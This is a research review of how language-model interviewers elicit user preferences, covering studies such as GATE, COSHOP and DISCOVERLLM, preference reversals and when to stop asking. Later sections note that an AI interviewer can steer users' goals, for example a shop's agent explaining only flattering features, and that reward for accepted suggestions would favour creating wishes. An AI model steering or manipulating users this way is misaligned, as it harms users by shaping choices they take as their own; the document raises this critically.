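An open question can bring up something the interviewer hadn't thought of, but the user has to compose an answer. The other forms are usually quicker to answer because the interviewer has already guessed what might matter, so they mislead when the guess is wrong.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared the first three forms with their main alternative, a written description. In its approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions a person, then uses the answers to predict that person's judgments. The conference version (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) covers the same experiment and adds some analyses.

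### The GATE experiment

A good way of questioning people should take little effort and produce a system that judges as they would. Li and colleagues express this as a quantity to minimize, averaged over users:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification and C(s) is the effort the user needs to produce it, such as the number of words typed. The user's judgments are f, the system's judgments based on the specification are f̂(s), and A measures how far the two disagree. The weights α and β set how much effort and disagreement matter.

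Suppose a two-minute description leads to five wrong article recommendations and a five-minute interview leads to three. If a wrong recommendation is as bad as two minutes of effort, the interview is slightly better, with a total equivalent to 11 minutes (5 + 6) compared with 12 (2 + 10) for the description. If a wrong recommendation is only as bad as one minute of effort, the description is better, at 7 minutes to the interview's 8.

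The researchers didn't choose any weights. They gave everyone up to five minutes and measured agreement, so the experiment shows what people got for their time but not whether the time was worth spending. There were three tasks:

- In content recommendation, participants said which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles they would like to read.
- In moral reasoning, they judged whether it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in 28 situations.
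- In email validation, they decided which of 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses. The researchers wanted their intuitions, not the official rules.

GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and asked a third group to judge cases it had invented. Others wrote a description of their preferences. For the article task, two more groups marked real news articles as interesting or not, one using random articles and the other using a selection that covered a wide range of subjects. Each of the 388 participants did one task with one method, so each combination had 19 to 31 people.

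Participants then judged the test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had written. If it gave a 0.8 probability that someone would like an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers measured minute by minute how much this score improved on GPT-4's score without any information, and took the area under the resulting curve. A method therefore did better if it drew out the same information sooner. They also subtracted the time GPT-4 took to reply, so slow replies didn't lower a method's result.

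### Where questions beat written descriptions

Open questions did significantly better than written descriptions in the article and email tasks, and about equally well in the moral task. Yes-or-no questions scored higher than descriptions in all three tasks, though not significantly in the moral task. With about 30 people per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage in that task.

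Speed accounts for some of the benefit. When Li and colleagues looked only at predictions made after the full five minutes, the interactive methods generally still did better, but not always significantly. They conclude that asking questions yields useful information early and that continuing may not be worthwhile after a point.

The email result is also weaker than it looks. Written descriptions were easy to beat because they made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than giving it no information. Only the invented cases improved its predictions significantly.

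Some participants described their own preferences incorrectly. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted user@domain.edu. People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how well they had covered their preferences. After they saw the test cases, their average rating of that coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 in the article task and from 5.4 to 4.8 in the moral task.

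Showing that participant an address ending in ".edu" would have exposed the mistake. But people don't always say why they accept or reject an example. Another participant rejected user.name+alias@example.co.uk, possibly because of the dot, the plus sign or the ending, and the interviewer would need to show more examples to find out which. Some people do volunteer a reason. When asked about taking bread from a large corporation, one participant said that taking it to feed their family would be fine, but taking it to get back at the corporation would not.

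People could answer GATE's yes-or-no questions however they liked. One person, asked whether they enjoyed articles about politics, replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes read about it. "Yes" and "no" buttons would not have allowed that answer, so the good results for yes-or-no questions may not apply to interfaces with buttons.

Participants rated how mentally demanding each method was, from 1 to 7. They generally found the interactive methods no harder than writing a description, and often easier, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. Open questions take more thought, but they still give people a starting point.

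The experiment doesn't establish which form is best. The researchers tested each form against the descriptions and the marked articles but not against the other forms, and the groups were too small to detect anything but large differences between them.

### Newer models and follow-up studies

The experiment used a GPT-4 model from June 2023. A current model might ask better questions, or it might infer more from a short description, which would reduce the advantage of asking.

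Li and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o, make the predictions from the old transcripts. Open questions still beat every alternative in the article task but fell behind in the email task. GPT-4o gave more weight to careless answers. One participant had said that an address doesn't need a period after the @ sign, then accepted user@domain.edu. GPT-4o predicted a rejection because of the earlier answer, while GPT-4 predicted that the participant would accept the address. Interviews can produce false rules just as written descriptions can, and a model that follows instructions more closely may make worse predictions from them.

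The researchers also repeated part of the article task with Mixtral, an openly available model, and found that it did about as well as GPT-4. (The paper is inconsistent about whether Mixtral asked open or yes-or-no questions.) But Mixtral tended to get stuck on one subject, even though its instructions told it to cover a broad range of interests. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

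*TO-GATE* (2025) describes a way to train models to avoid ineffective questions, with good results on standard tests. But language models played the users, so it doesn't show whether people would find the questions easier or more useful. The feed experiment by Popowski and colleagues, which used GPT-5 and real participants, better supports the general idea, but its interviewer mixed different kinds of question, so it doesn't show which kind helped.

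### Whether the questions changed people's judgments

A model could score well by changing what people want instead of learning it. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared the proportion of people who said "yes" to each test case after an interview with the proportion who did so after writing a description. The proportions were similar, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted preferences.

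The check could have detected only some kinds of shift. In the article task, it compared 30 people who had written descriptions with 92 who had answered GPT-4's questions. If half of each group would normally like an article, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points. An effect the size of the one in the feed experiment, where the interview made people rate posts more harshly, would lower a 50% share only to about 42%. A shift in the same direction across every article would be easier to see because it would move all the points on the researchers' graph.

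If questions about stealing bread made some people stricter and others more lenient, the shifts could cancel out and leave the average unchanged. The check would also miss any change that comes from reflection itself, since the people who wrote descriptions had been thinking about the same subject. Detecting these effects would require asking the same people before and after, ideally with a comparison group that did something unrelated in between.

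Participants could also look back at their conversation while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said earlier, but could not verify that they did.

### Agreeing with the interviewer

Another problem with yes-or-no questions is that people tend to say yes. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned about 1,800 Americans to versions of an online survey. In one version, a chatbot sorted each person's open answers into categories, such as "inflation" for their main concern about the country, and asked them to confirm the category.

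Respondents agreed with 92% to 96% of the suggested categories, depending on the question. Human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. Respondents know what they meant better than coders do, which could explain part of the gap. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, although the coders thought it was right for 10% to 40% of answers. The researchers attributed this to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree regardless of content.

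A user who is asked "So you'd like something lighthearted?" may therefore say yes when the description is only close enough. This may do little harm, because people who did reject a category often picked a similar one. Still, a user's agreement is weak evidence of what they want when the interviewer supplied the wording.

In another version of the survey, the chatbot asked people to say more. Their answers became more specific and included more reasons. The average conversation took six minutes instead of three, although some of that time was spent waiting for the chatbot. Around the first question, 2% to 3% more people dropped out. The extra text mostly used words already common in other people's answers, so the open follow-ups seem to have added detail but few new ideas.

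Yes-or-no questions work well when the user knows the answer and the system knows the possibilities. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot that must find a particular object in a home after an instruction such as "Find the cabinet". An earlier method asks open questions about each cabinet the robot comes across. In *ProCompNav*, the robot first looks at several cabinets, then asks a yes-or-no question about a feature that only some of them have, such as a metal surface, and rules out those that don't match the answer.

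On one set of tests, the robot found the right object 23.7% of the time, up from 10.5% with the earlier method. The simulated user's answers fell from about 110 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to about 4. When the robot asked open questions about several cabinets before choosing, it succeeded only 17.5% of the time, and the answers totaled 460 tokens. In a separate study, human participants preferred the yes-or-no questions to open ones.

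The simulated user had one object in mind throughout. A person who hasn't decided how frank a toast should be can answer a yes-or-no question just as briefly, but perhaps only because they haven't thought about it.

### Multiple-choice answers

Offering choices reminds people of possibilities and saves them typing. Zheng and colleagues had an assistant ask questions with two options, each described with one benefit and one drawback. Participants found these easy to answer, rating the extra effort 2.8 out of 7. They later asked for a change based on personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% among people who had answered no questions. However, the researchers had picked the best 18 questions from 54 that GPT-5 had written, and nobody can do this for an interviewer that writes its options during the conversation.

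The number of options in a question may matter less than its wording. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that questions from a search engine drew similar click rates whether they offered three options or more. Click rates for differently worded questions differed by as much as 500%. But a click doesn't show that the option was what the person wanted.

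Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, tested choices in a setting closer to an elicitation interview. Fifty Danish speakers imagined they were about to meet a designer about an organization's visual identity, and answered up to 17 questions to prepare. Each person got one of four versions, with or without an AI interviewer and with either typed answers or choices. The choices included pairs of opposite adjectives, pictures and colors. The AI, GPT-4o mini, generated options to suit each person's earlier answers, and people could always type an answer instead.

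Answers were clearer with the AI, and clearest when it also offered choices. Without the AI, offering choices made answers no clearer than typing. But the researchers' clarity score mainly measured legibility and grammar, with full marks for complete sentences without significant errors. Participants who clicked an option submitted text the AI had written, so the score may partly reflect the AI's grammar. The paper reports no similar gain in how specific or relevant the answers were. All four groups felt about equally prepared for the meeting.

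On a questionnaire scale from −3 to 3, participants rated dependability 0.64 points lower with the AI and 0.50 points lower with choices. They also rated efficiency 0.63 points lower with the AI. One person found the AI's choices "a bit too closed and mechanical", especially when none of them fit. Others complained about slow or repetitive questions and about being unable to go back and change an answer. The AI versions offered less freedom to move between questions, so a back button might have improved their ratings without any change to the questions themselves.

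One designer who later reviewed the system pointed out that a single word describing a brand would need some explanation before a designer could use it. A client who picks "playful" may mean bright colors or jokes in the text. A short open question after the choice ("What would make it feel playful?") would help, though the researchers didn't test this. Their AI asked for more only when a typed answer had fewer than 60 characters, so a long, vague answer got no follow-up.

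### Practical guidance

We suggest starting with an open question and offering options afterward. Studies of related problems support this order. Bond and colleagues found that students who saw sample objectives first later recognized more objectives that they had missed. *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* (2022) describes earlier research which found that open questions influence answers to the closed questions that follow. But none of this research tested whether starting with an open question leads to a better specification.

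Once the user has stated a rule, invented cases are a good way to test it, particularly cases near its edge. The GATE email task supports using invented cases when people find it easier to recognize what they want than to describe it. Yes-or-no questions and choices suit details the user has probably already decided.

Asking one question at a time is common advice, but it is largely untested. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its questions "bite-sized", and the feed interviewer and the requirements chatbot had similar instructions, but none of these studies compared single questions with several in one message. Asking one at a time makes sense when the next question depends on the answer. When the questions are unrelated, asking them together could reduce the user's waiting. Kwon and colleagues instead tested whether the robot should ask its questions in a row or spread them through the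 task, and participants preferred them in a row.

None of these studies compared the same interview questions with and without examples. Examples show people what kind of answer would help, but participants in the feed experiment often copied them. It is probably safer to give examples that differ widely and put them after the question, so that the user can think of their own answer first.

A "no preference" answer is also untested on its own, but the housing student who said "apartment" when she didn't mind shows why it could help. People in the survey rarely chose "none of the above", so adding the option may not be enough, and the interviewer should say that it's fine to have no preference. It should also offer "I haven't decided" as a separate answer, because someone who hasn't decided whether the toast should be frank may care a great deal about the result, while someone who doesn't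 mind can leave the choice to the system.

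## Helping people who have not yet formed a preference

When a user answers "I haven't decided", asking again won't help if they lack something they need in order to decide, such as a look at the alternatives. The interviewer then has to help them form a preference, and may influence which one they form.

### How a question can produce its answer

Economists traditionally assumed that people have a preference between any two options and that any fair question will reveal it. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argued that consumers often have no well-defined preference to reveal. People can process only a limited amount of information, so they construct a preference when they need one, using a strategy that depends on the task. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had made a similar argument in 1991.

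Some of the best evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people favor one option when asked one way and the other option when asked another way. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews more than two decades of these experiments. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran one of them on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Participants considered pairs of bets like this one, in which each chip was worth 25 cents:

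| Bet | If it wins | If it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips | 1/12 chance of losing 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips | 10/12 chance of losing 5 chips |

The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets win 9 chips on average. Participants first chose which bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

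Someone who gives these answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they think the safer bet is worth 8 chips and the long shot 12. An experimenter sells them the long shot for 12 chips, lets them swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and then buys the safer bet back for 8. They are now 4 chips poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people stuck to their answers even so.

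The form of the answer seems to explain the reversals. A price is an amount of money, so people asked to price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the risk, usually by too little. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of cash.

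Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding by using better incentives and tighter controls, but they still found the reversals. Other researchers eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present in a single conversation before an AI system acts.

The theory doesn't imply that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) puts groceries at the other extreme, because people have bought them so many times. Even with unfamiliar options, people work out specific preferences from more basic values, according to *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein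 and Slovic, 2006). Someone writing a retirement toast may care about honesty and about not embarrassing a friend, yet have no view on whether to mention the difficult year.

This person may have no answer when asked directly about the difficult year, or may give one that looks like a settled preference. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), an essay Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, describes how questions can affect people who don't know what they want. The questions can confuse them into giving random answers, hint at a "correct" answer, or make a vague opinion look clear and firm.

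The form of a question can also change which option people prefer. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a highway safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programs with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programs equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. An interviewer who asks "Which matters more to you?" may therefore write a different specification from one who asks "How much more would you pay?", even if both record the answers accurately.

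### Questions, examples and explanations

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) propose that different preferences require different kinds of help. Their user model, COPREF, uses a classification of product features from economics. The boots are their example, but they don't say which class each boot feature belongs to, so the last column is only one plausible reading.

| Type of feature | What the user needs first | What the agent should do | Hiking boots |
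|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing | Ask a question | Price |
| Experience | A look at real options | Show examples | Width |
| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | Explain | Depth of the lugs, the ridges on the sole |

In COPREF, the user's preference state is the set of features on which they have formed a preference so far. The set starts small, and a message from the agent adds a feature only if it mentions that feature in a way that suits the feature's type. Of the three types, a question works only for search features, though examples and explanations work for those too.

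Suppose a first-time hiker asks for boots and gives a size, a price and a color. The agent finds five pairs that match. Two are wide enough for the hiker's feet, and only one of those has deep enough lugs for the muddy trails they plan to walk. If the hiker chooses only by size, price and color, they have a one in five chance of picking the right pair.

A hiker who has never heard of lugs can't answer "What lug depth would you like?" But if the agent shows a narrow pair beside a wide one, the hiker may realize that their shoes always pinch, which leaves two of the five pairs the agent found. If the agent then explains that deep lugs grip well in mud but wear down faster on pavement, the hiker can pick the right one. The hiker could also have told the agent about the width and the mud before it searched, and then all five pairs would have been worth considering.

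Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people recruited by word of mouth, most of them probably under 30. Participants imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and answered questions about ten features, such as price, material and neckline. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then answered again.

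Every participant requested help at least once. Of these, 56% requested only examples or only explanations, and 44% requested both. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

These percentages count any written answer as a preference. Some participants may have written something because they felt they should after asking for help. The researchers did not check whether people would give the same answer a week later, or whether they would have liked the sweater. The study also had no group that answered the question a second time without seeing examples, so some people might have reached a preference without them. The finding that everyone needed help at some point, even when shopping for something as ordinary as a sweater, is more solid.

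Participants also differed in what they needed help with. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same class for everyone, so an interviewer can't rely on a fixed list of features to explain. It could instead offer the study's answer buttons, such as "I'm not sure, show me examples". That is easier to say than "I don't know", and the interviewer learns what to do next.

For some products, even an example may not be enough. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, studied a PowerPoint toolbar that suggested font styles, sometimes wrongly. Thirteen people imagined using different versions with the help of screenshots, and eight others tried them. Trying the toolbar helped people understand what an unreliable assistant would be like and appreciate its value over repeated use. But each comparison required 20 small tasks, which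 few users would put up with in an interview. A mixture of trying and imagining gave similar results in less time.

### Shopping agents that ask but don't explain

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, COSHOP, to test whether AI agents give this kind of help. Each test user is a language model standing in for a real customer, and the right item for that user is one the customer bought or rated highly. The benchmark has 100 users each for H&M clothes, films and books. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user then picks one, based only on the preferences it has formed by that point. The agent succeeds only if the user picks the right item.

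Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start. When it had to learn them through conversation, users picked the right item only 27.6% of the time. With GPT-5.2, users picked the right item 57.0% of the time when they could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% of the time when they needed examples or explanations for some features.

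| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The agents typically asked six to ten questions per conversation and showed about five to eight example items. But the median number of explanations was zero for all five models, even though their instructions summarized the theory and described the three types of feature.

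The agents' examples also often gave users nothing new to react to, because the item descriptions repeated what the user had already requested. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with ones that listed every feature in the catalog, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Such a list would be too long for a real shopper, but the result suggests that agents could do better by mentioning a few features the user hasn't brought up. Giving the agents the user's purchase history did not help significantly.

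GPT-4.1 mini, one of the weaker models, did best on films and books. It used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and did more searching on its own. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already made clear. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, which may do better. But the models in this test mostly could search and didn't routinely explain, and a more capable model won't necessarily start explaining unless someone trains or instructs it effectively.

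### What the simulated shoppers assume

The scores depend heavily on how the simulated users work. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications: a single example or explanation is enough for a user to form a preference, and the user never forgets it or changes their mind. Both make the simulated users easier to help than real people.

In one study, researchers classified product features by comparing each customer's purchases with the catalog. If a customer bought items with a feature much more often than the feature's share of the catalog would predict, the researchers treated the customer as able to answer a question about it. If the customer bought them about as often as predicted, they treated the customer as needing examples. If the feature was rare or the customer tended to avoid it, they treated the customer as needing an explanation.

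This produces some odd shoppers. The paper gives price as an example of something a user can simply state, but only 14% of the simulated H&M customers could answer a question about it, so an agent that sensibly asked about price would usually learn nothing. All 100 customers needed examples before they could say whether they wanted a detachable hood, and all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about a book's author. The drop from 94.3% to 27.6% therefore reflects both the agent's poor conversation and the unusual shoppers, and the benchmark can't separate their effects.

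Another language model read each agent's messages to identify which features the agent had asked about, and was right only 74% of the time. The test also accepts only one item out of tens of thousands, though a real customer might have been equally happy with a similar sweater.

COPREF's most important assumption is that users discover preferences they already have. Each simulated user has a target item from the start and prefers that item's value for every feature. An explanation of lug depth can show a user that they want deep lugs, but it can't change whether they want them. The older research instead describes people whose preferences depend partly on how someone asks.

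### Training a model to widen and then narrow

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to help users who can't yet say what they want. In their example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal and neutral, and the user wants "a unique tone" but can't say which. A very emotional draft feels like too much, and a milder one feels too distant. Seeing these two drafts helps the user more than being asked about tone. They realize only then that they want an essay that reveals something personal but stays emotionally restrained.

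The training uses simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from general to specific. One branch might run from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". At first the user knows only the general wishes. The model can uncover a more specific wish by asking about it directly or by writing something that satisfies it. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't work, because the user hasn't thought of an answer. Offering a dog or a rabbit to a user who turns out to want a cat counts as partial progress, since people also learn from what they reject.

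After each response, the model receives a reward:

reward = number of wishes newly uncovered − length penalty

The length penalty ranges from 0 for short responses to at most 1. A long draft that uncovers nothing can therefore score −1, while a short question that uncovers nothing scores 0 and three brief suggestions that uncover two wishes score 2. The model has to learn from the reward when to offer several options and when to settle on one, because a wide choice uncovers general wishes early on, while more specific wishes often come up only when the user sees a developed draft.

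Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, nearly always revised a single draft. In creative writing, 91% of its three-turn sequences consisted entirely of such narrowing. The first training step, which taught it to imitate the best-scoring responses, overcorrected. The model then tended to keep offering options, and 43% of the sequences consisted entirely of widening. Further training on comparisons between better and worse responses, followed by reinforcement learning, gave a more even mixture.

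The table compares Qwen3-8B without training, with written instructions to help users discover what they want, and after full training. "Uncovered" is the share of hidden wishes found within five turns, excluding those that every model or no model found. "Satisfied" is the share of the most specific wishes that the final piece fulfilled, excluding those that no model's piece fulfilled.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Instructed | Trained |
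|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Uncovered | 35.2% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| | Satisfied | 30.4% | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Technical writing | Uncovered | 40.7% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| | Satisfied | 33.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% |
| Drawing | Uncovered | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| | Satisfied | 32.0% | 35.6% | 38.6% |

The gains of over 10% in task performance that Kim and colleagues describe are relative. The trained model's finished work satisfied only two to three percentage points more of the users' wishes than the instructed model's. Its creative-writing conversations were also about a third shorter, so users got slightly better results with less reading.

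In technical writing, a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, uncovered no more of users' wishes after training than before. The articles in this task shared conventions that a draft had to follow before anything else mattered. The trained models offered options that varied these conventions too, which wastes time because the conventions are already fixed.

Instructions alone made Llama worse at all three tasks. It responded mainly by asking clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't answer because the researchers had built them that way. The result only shows how badly such questions would fail if real people were like these users.

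The study with people provides a more independent test. Seventy-five participants wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay, exchanging at least eight messages with the untrained model, the instructed model or a trained one. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, these figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so only one more person gave a high rating to the trained model than to the untrained one. Participants also rated the trained model higher early in the conversation and spent no longer on the task.

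Some participants felt the trained model had "anticipated" what they were thinking. Others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it removed an idea they had only asked it to adjust. The researchers found a real change of mind in only 4 of the 75 conversations. That supports their assumption that wishes mostly get more specific, at least during a short writing task with little at stake. People choosing a home or a medical treatment may change their minds more often.

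### Whether the interviewer shapes the goal

An interviewer that supplies examples and explanations can influence the goal it is trying to identify. Gregory and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people compared deaths from 34 causes, such as cancer and alcoholism, with a standard loss to society, saying how many times more or less serious each death was. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other.

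The two groups gave almost the same multipliers. For a death caused by alcohol, they averaged 0.91 and 0.89, which implies values of about $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. People seem to have had fairly consistent views about which deaths were more serious but no amount of money in mind, so they took one from the question. An agent that asks a first-time hiker "Would around $200 be right?" could set the hiker's budget in the same way.

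In experiments with AI interviewers, people seemed open to this kind of influence. Participants in the feed study often copied the interviewer's suggestions, and people in the online survey accepted nearly every category the chatbot proposed, although GATE's check found no overall shift in judgments. None of these experiments randomly assigned different suggestions to similar people, so we can't tell from them how much a suggestion changes someone's goal.

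A researcher could test an interviewer by adapting the design of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Its participants made some decisions without a chatbot and others after talking to one for a few minutes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used two versions of the chatbot with identical instructions, except that one also had to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Any difference between the decisions people made after talking to each version would come from that extra instruction or from chance. The researcher could similarly keep the interviewer's questions the same, vary the options that come with them, and compare the resulting specifications.

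The two simulations can't detect whether an assistant steers users, because every simulated user has fixed wishes from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people with no initial direction may form their wishes entirely in conversation, which gives the assistant more influence. Their training rewards the model only for uncovering a wish that is already in the simulated user's tree. Real users have no such tree, and if a company instead rewarded a model whenever a user accepted its suggestion, the model would be rewarded equally for creating a wish and for uncovering one.

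An interviewer can steer people without bad intentions. If a model offers everyone the same few tones for an essay, many people will end up wanting one of those tones. But some interviewers will have a motive to steer. A shop's agent may explain the features its expensive boots have and leave out the ones they lack. Fischhoff and colleagues note that advertisers and politicians try to get people to convince themselves that they want a product or a candidate, using the same influences that researchers and counselors have to manage.

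An agent also influences the choice by staying silent. If it never mentions width, the shop's ranking or the manufacturer's standard determines the width of the hiker's boots. An agent that writes a toast without asking anything has chosen how frank the toast will be. Gregory and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about surveys that ask people to put a price on nature. They thought the designers should see themselves "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", because respondents had no finished value to uncover.

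This is a good answer to anyone who wants the interviewer to keep quiet to avoid influencing the user's goal, but it's a weaker defense of any particular suggestion. A shopper may notice that a website has preselected an option, but they will probably regard an answer they gave in conversation as their own. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, saw the same difficulty for doctors. If patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't claim to be only providing information. MacLean thought doctors should consciously help patients without dominating them, though he had no simple rules for this.

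Some precautions follow from the experiments, although none of these studies tested them in an AI interview. The interviewer can explain an option's drawbacks along with its advantages. Hearing only that deep lugs grip better pushes the hiker toward them, so the interviewer can add that they wear down faster on pavement and let the hiker weigh the two. The interviewer can also let users name a budget before it mentions a figure.

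Asking about the same preference in two ways can reveal that it isn't settled. Suppose the hiker says waterproofing matters more than price but then won't pay $20 extra for it. Neither answer is necessarily the true one. The agent could point out the conflict and show the hiker two actual pairs, one waterproof and one $20 cheaper, before it buys anything.

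## Stopping and writing the goal down

An interviewer can nearly always think of another question, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule is a fixed limit. GitHub's Spec Kit, a free toolkit for writing a specification before an AI agent writes any code, has a command that asks developers about unclear points. Its template, *speckit-clarify*, allows at most five questions. With a fixed limit, the user knows roughly how long the interview can last. But five questions may be too many for a hotel booking and too few for a hospital's scheduling system.

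A checklist adapts better to the task. The feed interviewer, for example, moved to its next stage once the answers were clear, complete and specific enough. *Navigating the Unknown* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar rule in CARE, an assistant for open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. One of CARE's language models judges whether the needs recorded so far are enough to start on a plan. If they aren't, it sets another topic to ask about. But a checklist covers only what its author thought of, and a model can misjudge what is enough.

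Users can also end the interview themselves. They know how much patience they have left, but they often can't tell what is missing. The MBA students who were simply asked to review their objectives added only about half an objective each on average. As a safeguard, Spec Kit lets users type "done" at any point and then reports which parts of the specification are clear, partly clear or missing, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify.

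An interviewer could instead stop when the next question would take more time to answer than it would save. None of these rules includes this comparison.

### When the next question isn't worth asking

Suppose the user who asked an agent to tidy a photo folder is busy, so each question takes up 3.8 minutes, and the agent asks only yes-or-no questions. If the agent asks nothing, it adds date labels and the user loses 9 minutes on average. Asking whether the files have to stay where they are reduces the average loss to 5 minutes. The question saves 4 minutes and takes 3.8, so it is barely worth asking.

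If the user says yes, only the labels are left and the interview is over. If the user says no, the agent's best guess is folders by date, with an average loss of 5.6 minutes. Asking "Do you want them by date?" would reduce the loss to 2.2 minutes, and no other yes-or-no question would do better. That saves only 3.3 minutes, so the agent stops asking and makes folders by date. This guess is more likely to be wrong than right, but the wrong kind of folder takes only 10 minutes to fix.

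The rule can go wrong if the agent looks only one question ahead. This interview takes up 8.8 minutes on average, including the time spent answering, which is barely better than the 9 minutes lost by asking nothing. Asking about dates first saves only 3 minutes by itself, so an agent following the rule would not ask it. But a second question would then settle what the user wants, whichever way they answered the first. Together the two questions take 7.6 minutes and leave nothing to fix. An agent should therefore compare short sequences of questions where it can, although the number of sequences grows quickly.

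The number of questions needed also depends on their form. If the user could choose from all four options in the same 3.8 minutes, one question would be enough. Real requests usually have too many possible meanings to list, and the agent has to estimate how likely each one is.

Spec Kit uses a rougher method. According to Mintlify, it ranks possible questions by multiplying the impact of the answer by how uncertain it is. This score helps it choose what to ask first, but can't be used to decide when to stop because it leaves out the time the user spends answering. Spec Kit instead sets a limit of five questions.

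### How many questions people will answer

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured how long people keep answering clarifying questions. Each participant read about an Amazon product and then had to find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about its features. After every answer, the system showed pictures of the 16 products it ranked most likely. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

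The researchers ran two versions with different participants. In one, the system received the correct answer to each question, whatever the participant had said. In the other, it received the participants' own answers, 12% of which were wrong.

| | System got correct answers | System used participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
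| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Would use such a system in future | 61% | 40% |

People answered about twice as many questions in the second version but were less willing to use it again. They probably kept going because they hadn't found the product yet. The number of questions people answer is therefore a poor guide to how many they are happy to answer. In the first version's closing questionnaire, about half said they were willing to answer 6 to 10 questions.

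Even that figure is probably too high for most elicitation interviews. The participants were paid, had a specific product to find, took about seven seconds per question and could see their progress in the pictures. Someone deciding how frank a retirement toast should be has to think harder and may see no progress until the end.

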